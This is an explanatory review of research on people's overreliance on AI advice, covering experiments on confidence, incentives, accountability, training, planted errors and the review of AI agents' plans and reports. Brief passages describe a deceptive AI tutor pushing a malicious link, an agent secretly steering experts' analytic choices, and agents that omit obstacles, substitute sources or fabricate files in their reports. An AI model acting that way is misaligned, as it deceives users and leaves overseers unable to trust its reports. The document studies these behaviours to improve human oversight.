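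The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so in principle people could have added up to 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. But when the researchers used confidence to decide whose answer to take, accuracy rose only to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

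The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. For the other group, the AI divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and asked the person to answer those where its confidence was below 80%, usually about two. GPT-5-mini then combined all the subtask answers into one final answer. The results cover 122 questions, of which the AI alone got 46 right.

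| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without this help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Showing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and still 61% of the time when it was wrong.

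That interpretation needs care because accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, and the two gains may not really differ, given the wide uncertainty around them (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13 points). More importantly for designers, no group saw just one answer, so the experiment can't show whether two answers are better than one. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by telling people what to look for in a long story.

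Subtasks did not produce the same asymmetry, but they did not improve accuracy either. Compared with no help, accuracy was 7.7 points lower where the AI was right and 1.2 points higher where it was wrong, and neither difference was significant. Hiding the AI's answers protects people from its errors but also withholds its correct answers, which can remove the whole benefit of the advice. This is clearer in the house-price experiment, in the group that saw the evidence but neither the prediction nor the alternatives.

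The subtask result is harder to interpret for several reasons. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of asymmetry to people not seeing the AI's answers, but the interface they describe showed the AI's proposed answer to each subtask, though not to the whole question. The final answers came from GPT-5-mini, so their accuracy doesn't measure human judgment alone. The people "without this help" could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively.

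Much of the loss came from the way the AI divided the questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke this into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. All 17 deception questions ended with wrong answers. Without them, the published figures for each source imply an accuracy of about 31% with subtasks and 25% without help. Because this comparison leaves out the method's worst failures after the fact, it doesn't show that the method works overall, but it suggests that subtasks can work for some questions. They worked best on questions about long texts (54% against 35%), where the AI answered almost all the subtasks itself, and well on factual questions that people could look up one step at a time (49% against 32%). They worked badly on graduate-level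 science questions (17% against 36%).

### Describing the AI as having values

A designer can also change how people see the AI without changing its suggestions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people from India and the United States write two short texts, such as a description of their favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some participants first saw charts of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey.

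Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. Reliance was 36.4% among people who saw no charts and 23.8% among those who saw charts at the start. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing charts of the AI's values, either alone or next to their own. Reliance was 20% lower on average across the three groups with charts, but only the group that saw them at the start differed significantly from the group that saw none.

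Even that difference may not be due to the charts. The people who saw no charts answered the values survey before writing, while the group with the significant result answered it afterwards. The fairest comparison is between the people who saw no charts and those who also answered the survey first but then saw the AI's values alone, and the second group's reliance was not significantly lower. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

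If the charts improved people's judgment, people should have rejected suggestions that expressed values they didn't share and kept the others. But most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so people had little reason to reject them on those grounds. People who saw the AI's values next to their own should have been more selective still, yet they behaved much like the people who saw no charts. Among people who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's did use less of its text, which suggests they were using judgment. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the same was true of people who saw no charts, so the charts may not have caused this difference.

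The charts therefore seem more likely to have distanced people from the AI than to have helped them judge its suggestions. In personal writing, that distance may be what people need. People who saw the charts at the start wrote texts that were less alike, and 60% of their texts contained personal stories or specific reasons, compared with 39% of texts by people who saw no charts. But on a task with right and wrong answers, people who rely less on the AI in general will also reject more of its right answers. Researchers could distinguish this effect from better judgment by planting errors in the AI's suggestions, because better judgment would reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions more than acceptance of right ones.

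## Incentives, accountability, training and planted errors

The measures described so far change what reviewers see or when they see it. Employers can also pay reviewers for accuracy, make them answer for their decisions, train them, or plant errors to see who catches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Payment and accountability can make the effort more worthwhile, and training might change the attitude.

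### Paying for accuracy

In most experiments on AI advice, people have to give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

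In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI said they didn't know or left the answer blank on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using prerecorded wrong answers. The figures were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the fourth and fifth experiments, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer also appeared without participants asking for it.

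| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

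Without payment, people who had the AI gave about a third as many right answers as people who did not. They must therefore have dropped some answers they knew or could have worked out. Payment raised the share of right answers among people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. It also made them ask the AI about fewer of the six questions, 4.93 instead of 5.44 in the third experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. In the last two experiments, payment did not improve the accuracy of people without the AI, so the gain probably came from ignoring the AI more rather than from trying harder in general.

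Payment also made people with AI somewhat more willing to say "I don't know" in the last two experiments, but they still said it much less often than people without AI. Under these rules, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI were right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 76%, which comes to a loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI.

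Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that access to a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people believed the AI. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without. Someone who thinks an answer is 73.5% likely to be right should give it even if errors are penalized.

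Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the tool was nearly always wrong, though the researchers also cite its errors as evidence that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Trusting an AI about films may have been reasonable, because several newer models that the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The tool gave almost no right advice to reject, so any move away from it improved accuracy, and the experiments therefore can't show whether payment makes people more selective or just more sceptical.

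In other experiments, the effect of money has been mixed. A larger reward reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, where people could check the answer by looking, but the chance of a $120 bonus had no effect on Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, when people let an AI's answer override their own thinking. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of their experiments, with 359 participants, people who consulted the AI followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues note that incentives did not eliminate the pattern.

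### Answering for the result

Accountability means expecting to have to explain one's decisions to someone. Psychologists studied its effect on automation bias long before language models existed, mostly with simulated flights.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors, because they estimated the aid's reliability at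 about 82% when it was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that in an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

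What people are held accountable for matters because checking takes time. Suppose a reviewer can accept a recommendation in 10 seconds or check it in 60. In an hour, the reviewer can accept 360 recommendations or check 60. If the employer counts cases per hour, each check means five fewer cases, and the reviewer gets no credit for catching an error. If the employer counts right decisions, the reviewer gets credit whenever a check turns up an error. Accountability for throughput could therefore increase overreliance. How much is uncertain, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive.

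Any measure of accuracy also has to count both missed errors and wrongly rejected advice, because a reviewer blamed only for missed errors can avoid blame by rejecting anything doubtful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets the same requirement for tests of how well people work with AI.

Professionals have responded less clearly than students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference in simulated flights, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for every flight. But pilots who reported feeling more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found the same among both students and pilots. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply feel more accountable.

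In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Reminding users of their responsibility is a weaker measure. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain oneself. The hiring managers were responsible for the decision, but perhaps nobody was going to ask them to explain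 it.

Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what audience they will face. The second condition is a problem for employers, because a reviewer who knows that the manager likes the AI may find it easier to justify agreeing with it than overriding it. Hall (2015) points out that accountability can strengthen biases as well as weaken them, and agreement with the AI could be one of those it strengthens.

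### Warnings and training

Skitka's students received a clear, accurate warning but still followed most of the wrong instructions. A longer course might work better, and several recent studies have looked at doctors and medical students who had taken one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

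Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the errors did no harm on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases with wrong advice by about 28 points. The errors lowered scores substantially even though every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, but the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done even worse without it.

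Training may still help people get more out of good advice, which is a different skill from noticing bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI-literacy training.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students but, despite the lecture, worsened for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher influence ratings than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students who changed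 their rankings would naturally report more influence whether the change helped or hurt.

A little knowledge of AI may be a disadvantage. RAND mentions a study of clinical decision aids in which people with moderate knowledge overrelied on AI more often than novices or experts did.

Adding a cue at the moment of decision seems to help doctors trained to use AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 such doctors worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).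 The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects, and the overall score doesn't show whether doctors also rejected more good recommendations. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error.

Training can let people experience an aid's actual failures, which is more concrete than a lecture about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the relevant information before accepting later diagnoses, but still not all of it. This kind of training should help most when the AI's future errors resemble the ones people practiced on.

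### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Experimenters usually make the AI wrong in 25% to 50% of cases, as in the meal and hotel-review experiments. A workplace would probably soon stop using an AI that made so many mistakes.

On the cost-benefit account, if the chance of an error falls from 25% to 1%, the reward for a right answer has to be 25 times as large to make checking equally worthwhile. Payment and accountability therefore do less to encourage checking as the AI improves, unless the stakes rise.

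Rarity also affects people who are trying their best. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

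The size of this effect may not carry over from searching images to checking diagnoses or arguments, but there are signs of a similar effect. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports finding that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then had trouble detecting even obvious errors.

### Planting errors on purpose

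Weapons and bombs are rare in real luggage, so airports add artificial ones. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals the test and whether they passed. Screeners see more threats this way and get immediate feedback. Employers can also calculate a detection rate, which they couldn't do from real threats alone because those are far too rare.

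An employer could do the same with AI advice. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the employer adds 40 recommendations with planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 1% to 4.8%. If the reviewer catches 24 of the 40, the estimated recovery rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. Without the planted errors, the employer might never learn that there were 10 real errors or how many of them the reviewer caught.

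It is an open question whether planted errors with feedback would make reviewers better at catching real ones. Researchers who study AI advice often plant errors, but they do so to measure overreliance rather than reduce it. Bansal and colleagues gave every group feedback after each item, so the effect of the feedback is unknown. A proper test would give some reviewers planted errors with feedback and others neither, and compare how many real errors each group catches over several weeks.

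Reviewers might learn to look specifically for planted errors. If the employer creates these by changing numbers or swapping names, reviewers will get good at spotting such changes. They could then catch nearly all the planted errors and still miss a flaw in the AI's reasoning. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes would make the planted errors more realistic, but it can't cover kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

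More errors also make people more likely to reject advice in general. In the example above, suppose planting errors raises the share of real errors caught from 30% to 60% but lowers acceptance of right advice from 98% to 96%. The reviewer catches three more of the 10 real errors and needlessly rejects about 20 more of the 990 right recommendations. Planting is worth it only if a missed error is at least 6.6 times as bad as a needless rejection, before counting the time spent on the planted errors.

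Planted errors could also reduce trust in the AI, since Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability even without extra errors. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted should help them judge the AI's accuracy realistically. They may still resent an employer who sets traps for them, especially if the results affect their pay. The employer also has to make sure nobody acts on a planted error that the reviewer missed.

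### Losing the ability to check

Motivation and practice at spotting errors do little to help a reviewer who can no longer do the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how a short period of AI help affects later work without it. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, primed with the solutions, while the others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

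| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In the second experiment they used a pretest without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

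How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bastani and others with similar results. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, and a version designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm.

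The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over a year. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers and lost nothing by skipping, unlike a doctor or an engineer with a case to decide. As evidence about professionals, Liu and colleagues cite a study of deskilling among endoscopists who had worked with AI, but it was observational, so it can't establish the cause as a randomised trial could.

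If the effect does build up, overreliance could lead to more overreliance. Reviewers who mostly approve the AI's answers without first working through the cases stop practising. Their confidence may decline along with their skill, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research by Lee and Moray in which people went along with automation when they trusted it more than themselves. Regular cases without AI would give reviewers practice and show the employer whether they can still do the work they are supposed to check.

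## How people review the plans and reports of AI agents

Most reviewers in the experiments so far had one answer to accept or reject. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, gives its user much more to review. Before it starts, it may show an execution plan listing the steps it proposes to take. When it finishes, it delivers an agent report on what it did and found, often with a recommendation. Few researchers have studied how people review either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on human oversight has dealt with conventional AI.

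### What is different about a plan or a report

The conclusion of an agent's report depends on many choices and steps, and a reviewer who only asks whether the conclusion looks reasonable hasn't checked any of them. Four choices with two options each allow 16 versions of the same analysis, and the report usually presents one. Errors can also accumulate. If a report rests on 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 67% (0.98^20).

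The agent also selects the evidence. A radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the AI, but someone who reads an agent's literature review sees only the studies it cites. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about this kind of work for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Several said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle inaccuracies and tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed. The interviews don't show how much scientists would check under a deadline.

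Many of an agent's choices have no single right answer. When all the options are reasonable, no recommendation is wrong, so the overreliance rate is meaningless. Researchers can still plant clear errors in a plan and count how many people find them. They can also set the agent's preferences at random and measure how closely people's decisions follow them.

### Experts who adopted an agent's preferences

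People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The AI company tested this assumption in a randomised trial that it published in October 2026. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (the use of statistics to work out what causes what) analysed data with a coding agent.

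Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They had to assess whether the service made farms more productive, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

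The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
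| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision, and a separate flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences.

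Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

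Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) found that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

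But people who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted it, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed. This result probably comes from a few dozen decisions, since the agent usually spoke first. A coin flip decided which side the agent argued, so the switches don't show that it had the better case.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

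They may still have been aware of its influence. Someone who has to justify a method will naturally give the argument that convinced them, not say where they heard it. But a manager who reads the justification can't tell whether the analyst weighed both options or adopted the first one the agent proposed. Turner makes the related point that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

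### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference had less direct influence on whether people recommended extending or ending the service, shifting the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.11).

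However, the four earlier decisions affected the estimate that participants then compared with the board's target. In an exploratory analysis of only 50 people, which the researchers had not registered in advance, the preferences assigned to the agent for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An agent can therefore substantially influence a recommendation without arguing for it.

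Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want, and late registration weakens that protection. This matters most for borderline results such as the 17-point effect, and less for the 72-point effect, which would be hard to produce by choosing a favorable analysis.

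The study's design limits its conclusions more than its late registration does. The researchers instructed the agent to take a side and used only one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. An agent without such instructions might present the options more evenly, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

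### Why deference is not the same as error

Both options were defensible, so a participant who followed the agent did not make a mistake. An analyst with no preference between two reasonable methods loses nothing by using the one the agent suggests, and saves the time of comparing them. By contrast, Nonalgorithmic reports that the inferior options in Sabour and colleagues' experiment with manipulative advisers included a product that did not exist.

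Working with the agent may have improved the analyses. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. But the people who worked without the agent had chosen to do so and may have differed from the others in skill or effort, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the agent caused.

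The harm from deferring to an agent is easier to see across many analysts than in one analysis. Suppose 100 analysts working alone would split evenly between two methods. If they all use an agent that favours the first method, and follow it as often as the trial participants did, about 86 will choose that method. Readers of their reports may mistake this near-consensus for 86 independent judgments. The researchers warn that this could happen when many teams use the same model, including teams that review the safety of AI.

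An expert's signature on a report also means less if the expert deferred to the AI. An organisation that asks for the signature usually wants the expert's own judgment as well as assurance that the report contains no errors. As KIberblick points out, a reviewer who only looks for errors won't find a one-sided choice between two acceptable options, because neither option is wrong.

### Questions about an execution plan

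People who review an AI agent's plan can catch a bad choice before they use the result. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues had applied to single recommendations, would help people catch such choices. They planted clear errors in the plans, which let them measure overreliance.

The 214 online participants used an AI for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task they saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. The researchers had produced both in advance with GPT-4o, and everyone saw the same ones. Two of the five plans were sound, one had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. The drafts contained the same errors as the plans.

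Participants rated how ready the AI's work was for use, did the exercise assigned to their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

- The assumptions group selected a step and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words.
- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- The combined group answered both kinds of question.
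- The control group only clicked a button to continue.

The researchers counted feedback as overreliant if it accepted a faulty plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The table shows which differences between the groups were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Comparison | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
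| Overreliance | Assumptions lower than what-if | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Overreliance | All other pairs | No |
| Underreliance | All pairs | No |
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions higher than what-if | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Accuracy of feedback | All other pairs | No |
| Rated helpfulness | Combined higher than assumptions or what-if alone | Yes |
| Rated helpfulness | What-if compared with assumptions | No |

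Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance the most, but overreliance in the assumptions group did not differ significantly from that in the control group. The experiment therefore shows that asking about assumptions works better than asking what-if questions, but not that it works better than asking no questions. The same is true of the combined questions, so there is no evidence that adding more questions helped.

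According to the abstract, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the difference was not significant. People rated the combined questions as significantly more helpful than either kind alone, but the combination took more effort and did not significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose between these designs by asking users would probably still pick the combined one.

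Ghosh and colleagues also compared accuracy using a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks. After this adjustment, the assumptions group was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). This contradicts the unadjusted figures and makes the result harder to interpret, although the paper describes the two analyses as consistent.

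The model also reverses the result for tasks with planted errors, on which people were less accurate in the unadjusted figures but more accurate after adjustment. If the researchers accidentally coded accurate answers as inaccurate, that would explain both reversals, and the assumption questions would be significantly better than no questions after all. Confirming this would require checking the data.

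GPT-4o generated the possible assumptions listed for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions came from a template. The listed assumptions may therefore have hinted at the errors, as the questions in Danry and colleagues' experiment did. Neither kind of question points directly to a missing step, because people can only select steps that the plan contains.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. Before answering the questions, five of the 12 had concentrated on the draft, and three had consulted the plan only occasionally. The questions made people look at steps they had skipped and return to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person noticed that the plan relied on information that the task did not provide.

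### Taking part in the agent's work

People can also change the plan themselves or supervise each step as the agent carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how user involvement in planning and in execution affected the results. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. A language-model agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

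Users could repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the outcome. But their involvement did not bring their trust closer to the quality of the result. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took considerable mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. Making a good plan worse resembles underreliance, and a study that counts only corrected errors would not measure this.

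An agent can get far ahead of its user on a more open-ended task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as they thought aloud. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

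The agent tended to construct the outcome it was predicting from the same variables it then used to make the predictions. For example, it might count everyone whose meeting hours drop sharply as having left, and then use meeting hours to predict who will leave. Its predictions would nearly always match the outcome it had constructed, but they couldn't be used to tell who really resigned. In pilot tests, the reported accuracy of models built in this circular way was around 90% or more.

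Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work and did not notice it. Four of these 11 had relatively high expertise in data science. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists with enough experience to count as experts. Two other participants had the agent check its own work, and both missed the flaw in their models.

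Participants with high scores for understanding had completed less of the required work, 30% on average compared with 76% for the rest. One data scientist understood everything but had finished only an eighth of the task. Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't explain how their models worked. Understanding did not clearly improve the work within 30 minutes, since the difference in validity between the two groups (62% and 51%) was not significant.

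Self-reports would not have revealed these problems. Participants who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but their work was no better. Those with less expertise also tended to overestimate how much they would stay involved, by about one point on a five-point scale.

The participants then reviewed another analysis without any AI. More than half caught most of the errors apparent from the text itself. For example, 70% noticed that an analysis of how people used a piece of software had wrongly excluded those who had not adopted it. But almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For instance, no participant noticed that the analysis reported correlations very close to zero, such as −0.005, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

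This small study from one company presents its findings as hypotheses. The original task allowed applicants several days, so reviewers with more time might do better. Still, a reviewer can read a whole report attentively and never compare its claims with its numbers, and the document in this study contained everything people needed to catch the misread correlation.

### What the report leaves out

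Other errors leave no trace in the report. For example, an agent may find that a file it needs is missing, carry on without it and not mention the problem in its report.

Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in 10 of 100 tasks. The table shows what happens when it mentions fewer of these obstacles.

| | Obstacle mentioned in 7 of 10 cases | Obstacle mentioned in 4 of 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that mention no obstacle | 93 | 96 |
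| Of these, reports with an unmentioned obstacle | 3 | 6 |
| Chance that such a report omits an obstacle | 3.2% | 6.3% |

The chance nearly doubles, but a reader can't see the difference in any single report. If the agent doesn't mention that a file was missing and writes as though it had completed the work, closer reading will reveal the omission only if it makes the report visibly inconsistent. Otherwise, the reader has to compare the report with something else, such as the record of the agent's actions or the list of files it should have used.

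An agent might work around a problem and leave it out of a short summary as a minor detail, without intending to hide it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files.

Of the omissions in Ai2's list, sources are harder to check than methods or files. A log can show which files an agent opened, and a reviewer can compare those with the files the task required. But an important study that the agent never found will not appear in the report or the log, so the reviewer would have to know about it already or search for it independently.

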